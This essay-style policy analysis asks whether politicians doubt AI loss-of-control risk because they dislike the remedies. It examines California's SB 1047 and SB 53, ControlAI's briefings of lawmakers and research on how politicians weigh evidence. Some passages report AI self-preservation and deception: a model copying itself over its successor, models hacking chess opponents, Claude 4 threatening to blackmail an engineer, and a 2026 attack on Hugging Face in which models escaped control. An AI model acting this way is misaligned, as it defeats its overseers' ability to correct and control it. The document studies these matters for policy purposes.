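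In the update, Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", which the industry could also have written. But they give other reasons for preferring it, chiefly that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't gain much time. Thompson had proposed a drastic remedy for misuse, and they rejected the remedy but still believed in the threat. The next day, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they acknowledged mounting evidence that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This evidence is awkward for people who expect humans to remain closely involved, yet Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged it while still arguing against restrictions.

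### The claim that talk of extinction helps the industry

Some critics believe that warnings about extinction don't threaten AI companies. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril argues this in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that follows automated decision-making in Europe. If he is right, the solution aversion hypothesis fails at its first step, because policymakers who hear about losing control of AI think of voluntary promises instead of a slowdown.

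Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better tactic than the tobacco industry's. In December 1953, cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence about smoking by calling for more research, and other industries later copied them. AI executives, he says, talk about a future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and they present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its own catastrophic risks.

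He supports this with events from 2023. In March, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of an open letter about extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. Earlier official documents, from the United States in 2016 and Europe in 2021, had listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society.

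The strongest part of this argument is von der Leyen's speech, because it shows a powerful official responding to a warning of extinction with a remedy that placed little burden on the companies. The rest is weaker, because other explanations are possible. Executives who failed to pause may have been insincere, but each would also have fallen behind competitors by pausing alone. Von der Leyen could have wanted a lighter AI Act for other reasons, such as helping European companies compete. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plan. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

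Many of the executives with the most to gain have not warned that AI could cause human extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven in a 2023 New Yorker profile. It would be odd for them to leave such warnings to others if the warnings were so good for business.

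*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what arguments of this kind must prove. For example, the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment requires that the increase is real, that the talk caused it, and that it draws effort away from those harms. The paper questions every step and points out that corporate communications also show strong concern about present harms that could damage a company's brand. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

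Kayser-Bril and Andreessen both argue that AI executives profit from alarm, but Andreessen says it brings heavy regulation that keeps out competitors, while Kayser-Bril says it helps companies avoid regulation. Both were describing 2023, when von der Leyen was associating extinction with voluntary rules and Andreessen was associating it with airstrikes on data centres. The first link in the hypothesis therefore seems to hold for some audiences and fail for others. By September 2026 it held more widely, at least in Washington. Futrelle reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that the resignation set off new demands in Washington for regulation. Kayser-Bril could fairly reply that someone resigning in protest isn't carrying out the industry's strategy.

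### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Kayser-Bril's most easily tested claim is that attention to future catastrophe makes current harms seem smaller. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

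The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's and gives p-values adjusted for multiple testing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
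|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not comparable | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception is a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which the distraction argument predicts and which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Study 3 had more participants and did not reproduce it. Judging by the unadjusted p-values, the two studies have similar standard errors, about 0.15 each, so it is reasonable to take a simple average of their results. The average is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.05. Some distraction is therefore possible, but it would be slight on a ten-point scale. People in every group also rated immediate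 harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one kind of danger. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a parliament that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in its review of the research, concluding that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's argument is mostly about politicians and journalists, so testing it would require comparing the hearings, budgets and draft laws devoted to each kind of risk before and after the spring of 2023.

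## California's two frontier AI bills, 2024 and 2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, twice got the California legislature to pass a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 placed much lighter duties on developers, so the two bills look a little like the 2014 climate experiment, which varied the remedy and kept the threat the same. But a good deal else also changed in the year between the bills.

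### What each bill required of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

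The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mostly on disclosure and sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

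| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats named | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crime-like conduct by a model with limited human oversight; comparable harms | The same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
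| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden, but the developer must follow its own framework |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest fines on developers | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
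| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53's cap of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. (The comparison slightly flatters SB 1047, whose big fines applied only when a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's can apply to a missing report.)

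### Where loss of control appears

SB 1047's weapons clause is about misuse. Its cyberattack clause covers both a model that gives a person precise instructions and one that carries out the attack. The clause closest to loss of control covers a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. That would include both a system acting against its makers' wishes and one that a criminal had deliberately set loose. The words "loss of control" do not appear in the definition, and the examples in the bill's opening findings are all weapons.

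SB 53 addresses loss of control more directly than the 2024 bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk separately lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user," and its findings list loss of control next to hacking and biological attacks. Developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their monitoring.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, the most obvious remedy for loss of control. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of SB 53 that would only have required developers to disclose whether they could do so. The version Newsom signed doesn't mention shutdown. The legislature therefore named the threat more openly in SB 53 than in SB 1047, but asked companies to do less about it.

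This is roughly what we would expect from solution aversion, since a threat should be easier to acknowledge when little follows from doing so. But a statute's wording reflects what a majority would accept, and the bills' author evidently took the danger seriously both times.

### The objections to SB 1047

Most of the companies and trade groups that fought SB 1047 objected to the duties it would impose. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm also known as a16z, wrote to Wiener that the $100 million threshold would soon cover start-ups, that auditors had no agreed standards to apply, and that hackers could exploit a compulsory "kill switch". It also criticized the requirement that executives certify vague risks under penalty of perjury. Later amendments addressed some of these objections. The final bill limited the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control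 and required a signed statement of compliance without mentioning perjury.

A year earlier the firm's co-founder had dismissed extinction risk as a category error, but the letter doesn't make that argument. It calls Wiener's aim "laudable" and says the bill's benefits to California would be "essentially nil", partly because making bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. In the earlier calculation, this puts r, the share of the danger that a law would remove, close to zero without changing p, the probability of the danger. The point about existing crimes is fair for misuse but doesn't address loss of control, because a criminal law can't deter a model that acts on its own.

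OpenAI also did not dispute the danger. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that the company argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive away talent, and that the country needed a federal framework. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision of the bill. The state chamber of commerce and its allies likewise told legislators that they shared the goal of safe AI but thought it should be pursued at the federal level (CalChamber, 2024).

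The complaint most relevant to the hypothesis came from NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its co-signatories, who wrote that the bill's fundamental problem was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They were in effect asking for a targeted control. Yet Fortune (2024) had introduced the same bill as an attempt to stop people using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The industry fiercely resisted a bill that the press had described in terms of misuse, apparently because of where it placed the duties. This supports the idea that companies care a great deal about the remedy, but it weakens the idea that accounts of AI risk focused on misuse avoid resistance because their remedies are mild.

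Some opponents called the danger speculative, most clearly Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from Silicon Valley. In a letter of 7 August 2024, posted on the House Science Committee Democrats' website, Lofgren told Wiener that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. After the legislature softened the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that there was still no evidence to justify such a restrictive law, and that it prioritised "speculative misuse" over misuse people could already observe, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography.

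Their doubts therefore covered catastrophic misuse as well as loss of control, which the hypothesis does not predict. They also welcomed the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting, whereas people who had talked themselves out of believing in a danger to avoid an expensive remedy might lose interest in cheap ones too. Still, doubts about the evidence appear in the letter of 19 August next to worries about California's economy and America's lead over China, and a reader cannot tell whether the doubts or the worries came first.

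### The objection from open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models objected more specifically that SB 1047 made them responsible for both a model and its "derivatives," including unmodified copies and copies that someone else had lightly retrained. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot monitor use or withdraw access, as it could if it ran the model only on its own servers, and others can remove the safeguards. If the law forbids release whenever a derivative poses an unreasonable risk, withholding the parameters may be the only sure way to comply.

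Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in open-source AI developers, argued that the bill favoured closed models, and that open models increase competition and can be inspected by outsiders. Lofgren and Eshoo added that Californians could still get a model released in another state over the internet, so the restriction would do little to stop anyone building a weapon.

This argument is about cost and effectiveness, and it is hard to reconcile with doubt about the threat. If nobody could turn a published model into a weapon, the ban would seldom apply. Developers could reply that legal uncertainty is expensive even when the danger is imaginary, since a court might later disagree with them about what was reasonable. But the duty would be heaviest for developers whose models were most dangerous to publish.

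### The veto message

"To those who say there's no problem here to solve", Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message, "I disagree." He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that developers must adopt safety protocols.

He objected to the remedy, arguing that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He said it would also impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used for something risky. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

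Newsom rejected a burdensome remedy and affirmed the problem in the same document, which counts against solution aversion if the document is read as a statement about catastrophic AI risk in general. A sceptic could say he had nothing to lose by affirming the risk, since doing so made the veto easier for the bill's supporters to accept. But it also exposed him to the charge that he saw a danger and failed to act. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, made much the same charge in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, calling the veto a "dangerous gamble".

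In the message, Newsom mentioned bad actors, critical infrastructure and national security, but not AI systems that escape human control. It is less clear, then, whether he accepted that danger, doubted it, or had not thought about it separately.

One of his reasons also fits poorly with his decision to sign SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties. In one respect, SB 53 therefore concentrates even more on the biggest developers. Perhaps the threshold mattered less to him in a law that only requires disclosure, particularly as SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. Or perhaps the weight of the duties mattered more in 2024 than his veto message suggested, but under either explanation he was objecting to a remedy.

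### How positions changed for SB 53

SB 53, the lighter bill, won over some of the industry. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. After the amendments, it wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. The following year it endorsed SB 53 outright. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes Anthropic as preferring disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic took the danger seriously throughout and changed only its view of the proposed remedy.

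CalChamber and two other trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, said they would oppose SB 53 unless it was amended. They began by saying that they shared the goal of "safe and responsible development", repeating almost word for word an assurance CalChamber had given in 2024. They complained that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty.

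They also wrote of the "very real risks" from small but malicious models, and used those risks to argue that the new bill covered the wrong companies. They presented this as consistent with their position on SB 1047, so it probably doesn't reflect a change of belief, although it sounds like a stronger admission of danger than before.

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed both bills. In 2024, both signed a coalition letter asking for the veto, according to the Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The committee's list of registered positions on SB 53 does not include OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz, two of the most prominent opponents in 2024. They may have found the new bill tolerable, or left others to oppose it.

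Senate support hardly changed between the two bills. The final vote on SB 1047 was 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists a vote of 29 to 8 for SB 53. If the severity of the duties had decided the votes, SB 53 should have done much better. However, the Senate had a large Democratic majority and both bills had a Democratic author, so the votes may mostly reflect party.

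### What SB 53 costs the industry

The Assembly committee said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach". Anthropic told the committee that the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. If so, the bill mainly adds legal risk and some paperwork for those developers. Anthropic saw a benefit in the requirements because competitors could no longer save money by abandoning their safety disclosures.

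Enforcement is light too. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so there is little official evidence of how the law has worked in its first year.

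The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates how little SB 53 may require developers to report. The law treats a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, a developer whose models broke into another company without hurting anyone would have to report it only if the damage reached the law's catastrophic scale, or if the models had deceived the developer in a way that the test was not designed to provoke. SB 1047 would have covered any unrequested autonomous behaviour that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The committee lists the narrower wording among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

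### Why the second bill succeeded

SB 53 names loss of control more openly than SB 1047 did, plausibly in part because of new evidence. In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047 as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A year later, its analysis of SB 53 cited experiments with existing models. In those experiments, a model due for replacement copied itself over its successor, others hacked their opponent when losing at chess, and Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer. The committee noted that experts still disagreed considerably about the size of the risk.

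Newsom had also asked for better evidence, and after the veto he convened a working group to provide it, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. In its June 2025 report, the group warned that sufficiently capable AI systems may develop deceptive behaviour and get around oversight. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a roadmap for regulation. He could therefore sign SB 53 as the evidence-based law he had asked for, without changing his position.

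Lobbying explains the lighter duties better than the experiments or the report do, because stronger signs of danger would normally justify a stricter law. The report had emphasized independent evaluation, but the legislature dropped the audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, but the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee attributes all three changes to opponents' concerns.

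Federal politics alone could have led Newsom to sign SB 53. In 2024 Newsom, OpenAI, CalChamber and Lofgren all pointed to work under way in Washington. By September 2025 the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) cited the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive AI policy as a reason for the state to act. Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) pointed out that Congress might still override state laws. SB 53 allows for federal action by letting developers meet its incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal rule.

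Newsom could have vetoed the 2024 bill and signed the 2025 one without changing his view of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he put the expected loss from catastrophic AI at 10 in both years. A bill that removed half of that loss would have a benefit of 5, so it was worth vetoing at a cost of 8. A bill that removed only a tenth would have a benefit of 1, so it was worth signing at a cost of 0.5. This reasoning matches what he wrote in 2024 better than solution aversion does.

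We can't tell from these bills whether people doubt loss of control more than misuse because of the remedy for loss of control, since each bill addressed both threats with the same duties. Neither bill required a slowdown. SB 1047 came closest by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but it set no limit on training. Newsom, Anthropic and CalChamber all changed their positions between the two bills, but none of them had initially called the danger imaginary.

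## How legislators and officials respond to warnings of lost control

Votes and letters about a bill show only what politicians are willing to say in public. ControlAI, a campaign group, has a more direct record of their reactions because it meets politicians privately and tells them that superintelligent AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity. The group wants a worldwide ban on building such systems, but the statement it asked British politicians to sign was much milder. Its briefings are therefore an imperfect test of how officials react when a warning of lost control comes with a severe remedy.

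### What ControlAI asked British politicians to sign

García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she and her ControlAI colleagues briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from across the parties in a first round between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About one in three agreed to support the campaign publicly, although people had warned the group that no lawmaker would endorse such strong wording.

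ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for helping science and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

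Signing this statement puts a politician's name on the campaign's website but commits them to very little. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, although the one about security is a direct claim. The government had already promised the regulation it calls for, and the statement leaves open what that regulation would require. It doesn't mention a pause or a ban, so someone who wanted a law as light as California's SB 53 could sign it in good conscience.

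The one-in-three figure therefore measures the share of politicians who will endorse a warning about superintelligence when the formal request is for unspecified regulation. Some of those who declined may have been thinking of a ban, since the group is open about its larger aim. Andrea (2026), reporting the campaign's results, writes that averting the risk means preventing the development of superintelligence altogether.

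### Later rounds and harsher remedies

According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and won over about 48.5% of the politicians it met who had not already supported it. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatories, so many of the 125 probably signed without a meeting. If the first 70 meetings produced about 23 signatories, the next 90 produced about 55, a success rate of roughly six in ten.

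The improvement could reflect a growing belief in the danger, but García Martínez and her colleagues had also been refining their pitch, and a list that already has 100 names is easier to sign. The attack on Hugging Face can't be the reason, because it came afterward, in July 2026.

In the United States, ControlAI's briefings combined the warning with a severe remedy. ControlAI reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff on extinction risk and the need to prohibit superintelligence globally. Most were staff, since lgonza counts only 18 members of Congress. ControlAI doesn't say how many agreed. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that two progressives have since proposed a ban, but their proposal doesn't show how the people briefed reacted. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also explicitly calls for an international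 prohibition, and Matthias David Mieves has signed it, but the German campaign is too new to compare fairly with Britain's.

The best evidence of how legislators respond to a severe remedy is a British letter. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 to back a bill against building superintelligence. Four of the five signatories Stan names are also on ControlAI's list of supporters. If nearly all the others are too, as many as three-quarters of the campaign's Westminster supporters may have moved from backing vague regulation to backing a ban.

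This is evidence against the idea that the prospect of a ban made these politicians doubt the danger. However, they had already taken a public position, and people tend to stick to positions they have taken publicly. A proper test would present the ban to politicians who had never heard of the campaign and the milder request to a similar group.

### How far to trust the campaign's figures

ControlAI is reporting on its own success. García Martínez worked for the group, and lgonza, who acknowledges the conflict of interest, belongs to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. The signatories' names are public, so anyone can count them, but the success rate is harder to check because it also depends on how many people listened and declined.

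Politicians who accept a meeting about AI and extinction are also unlikely to be typical. Fewer than one in ten of Britain's parliamentarians have signed, so the campaign's true support is below 10% if everyone it never met would have refused, and about half if they would have signed at the same rate as those it met. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

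More importantly, ControlAI's campaign mostly reached backbenchers and peers, who don't have to answer for growth or foreign investment. lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. Solution aversion should be weakest among backbenchers and peers, so their willingness to sign is weak evidence of how ministers who have spent years courting the industry would respond.

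### The objections officials raised

García Martínez describes four objections in enough detail to compare with the theory.

| Objection | What it disputes | Fit with solution aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment | The speakers' honesty | Poor, because the suspected motive is money, not a wish for regulation |
| ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes" | The evidence, judged from personal experience | Poor |
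| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | How likely the harm is | Possible |
| Governments can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet | Whether any remedy would work | None, because the speaker accepts the danger |

The objection about boards is the only one that could easily be solution aversion, since a politician who believes that companies will police themselves has no need to consider a law. But García Martínez found that most people soon dropped the idea when she asked whether boards always prevent harm. If they had held it to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, they ought to have been more reluctant to give it up.

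Nobody on her list objected that regulation would hurt British companies or help China. Perhaps nobody thought so, but she wrote her account as advice to other campaigners, so it may favour objections that have a good answer. She also warns that parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. The request may have been too mild to provoke complaints about cost. By her estimate, 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, so many may not have connected the warning with any particular policy until she mentioned one.

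*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion with AI executives and academics that April, in which industry and competition came up. Eric Burlison, a Republican, marvelled at automated factories and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. But Eli Crane, also a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, a witness who founded a technology think tank, denied the danger most flatly. He didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room, but he still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

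A legislator can also accept the warning and still support the industry. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the British campaign. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean both recognizing superintelligence as a security threat and investing heavily in British AI. Her position may be easier to hold in Britain than in America. She complains that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and if it does, a slowdown would mostly hurt foreign companies.

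### Whether the evidence for loss of control is weaker

Officials may doubt the risk of losing control of AI more than the risk of misuse simply because there is less evidence for it. If so, solution aversion is not needed to explain the difference.

The most systematic review is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026). They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to, covered the whole of that property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. Regardless of its findings, a study that failed badly on any of these criteria was classed as "speculative".

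Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Twenty supported the presence of the dangerous property and five went against it, but none of the twenty received the top grade, "highly plausible". Six properties were rated "weakly plausible", including deception and self-preservation. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because its two studies disagreed. Situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible".

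Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating measures the quality of the evidence, not probability. Their verdict is more credible because Uuk and Koivula work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause, and a higher rating would have suited their employer better.

They also explain why the evidence might look weak even if the danger were great. A responsible researcher can't release a model into the world to see whether it resists capture, so the most dangerous abilities may never get a realistic test. And loss of control depends on a longer chain of events than many other risks do. Suppose a misuse account has two steps, a person who wants to cause harm and a model able to help. A loss-of-control account might have four: the model can act on its own, is inclined to act against its makers, hides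 this from them, and can resist being shut down. A listener who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, will put misuse at

0.8² = 64%

and loss of control at

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

This listener has equally good evidence for every step and no opinion about remedies, yet still finds misuse much more believable. The numbers are illustrative. Uuk and colleagues didn't grade the evidence for misuse by the same method, so the size of the real gap is unknown.

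Their review is also dated, because it covers only systems available by mid-2025. The later attack on Hugging Face provides evidence the laboratory studies lacked, since the target was a real company and nobody had staged the escape. It is only a partial demonstration, because OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability and so had asked for some of this behavior.

By the end of 2026 Britain's prime minister considered the danger much more than "weakly plausible". On 30 November he warned a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self 2026, *Burnham*). The official advice behind the warning was more guarded. In a letter he quoted, the government's AI Security Institute reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models is speeding up development, but called it "highly uncertain"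 how far this would go (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

Between 2025 and 2026, the evidence grew, more British politicians endorsed the warning, and the remedies under discussion became harsher. This combination is what we would expect if politicians were responding to the evidence. Solution aversion predicts that harsher remedies would have made the warning harder to believe, although an effect of a few percentage points could easily go undetected amid everything else that changed.

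### Experiments on how politicians judge evidence

Weak evidence can explain officials' doubts only if they can recognize it. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave somewhat less weight to unrepresentative samples and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When a study reported a large effect, its quality did not change how much it persuaded them. This suggests that few politicians doubt loss of control because they have noticed that the experiments behind the warnings don't generalize, and that more probably doubt it because they have never seen it happen.

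Other experiments have tested whether politicians interpret evidence to suit their views. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* lists Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) among the few who have studied this in working politicians. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did, a far larger group than the 40 Republicans in the climate experiment. The councillors first said whether they preferred public or private providers for public services. Later they saw invented figures on how many users were satisfied with two schools, or with two suppliers of road maintenance, and had to say which had done better. The better one always had 84% satisfied users and the other 75%, but the councillors had to work out the percentages themselves.

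When the schools or suppliers had neutral labels such as A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When one was public and the other private, the councillors whose views best matched the right answer gave it 84–98% of the time, compared with 38–61% for those whose views clashed with it most. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

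More evidence didn't help. In a further experiment, councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures about rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap between its natural supporters and opponents widened from 28 points with one set of figures to 50 points with five. This was mostly because supporters became more accurate, while opponents hardly changed. (When the public provider was better, the widening was not statistically significant.)

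The neutral labels make this stronger evidence of bias than most of the experiments on remedies, because they show that the councillors could do the arithmetic. Some may have guessed from the label to save effort, which would be careless but not motivated. The task also resembles solution aversion but is not quite an instance of it. Admitting that the private school did better supports a policy some councillors dislike, but it does not require them to believe in a danger.

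Danish citizens showed a bias of about the same size, so politicians don't seem to be unusually prone to it. But the bias may be harder to reduce in politicians. When Christensen and Moynihan required people to justify their answers in a follow-up, the bias shrank among the public, particularly those interested in politics, but politicians resisted the intervention. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that the job makes politicians resistant, rather than that resistant people go into politics. An official who hates the idea of a slowdown may therefore be hard to persuade with further studies of AI deception.

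That prediction comes from schools and roads. The closest evidence on AI itself is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats supported regulating AI much more than Republicans did, but the parties held similar views about most of its risks and benefits. If disliking regulation made people doubt the dangers, Republicans should have seen fewer risks than Democrats did.

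Between the two surveys, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Over the same year, support for regulation among Republicans, who had been among the least inclined to regulate, rose from 43% to 68%. As officials became more worried, many Republicans came to support regulation instead of dismissing the worry. But the questions covered matters such as surveillance, misinformation and jobs, not loss of control, and "regulation" is a much milder remedy than a ban. Few local officials have a frontier developer in their district to protect.

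### The renaming of the safety institutes

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many people took the new names as a sign that both governments were shifting their attention from loss of control to misuse. This would fit the solution aversion hypothesis, since both governments wanted AI investment.

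The reading is more plausible for the American body. Uuk and colleagues say it focuses primarily on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the mandate of South Korea's institute includes loss of control. Even so, a narrow mandate is weak evidence of disbelief. An agency with limited staff might choose weapons and hacking because they are easier to test.

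The British institute's new name was misleading. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference the month the name changed. García Martínez quotes him warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from malicious people, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The institute's letter of November 2026 shows that it was still assessing whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which is one of the main routes to losing control. The letter doesn't show how much of the institute's budget goes to the subject, or whether that share has fallen.

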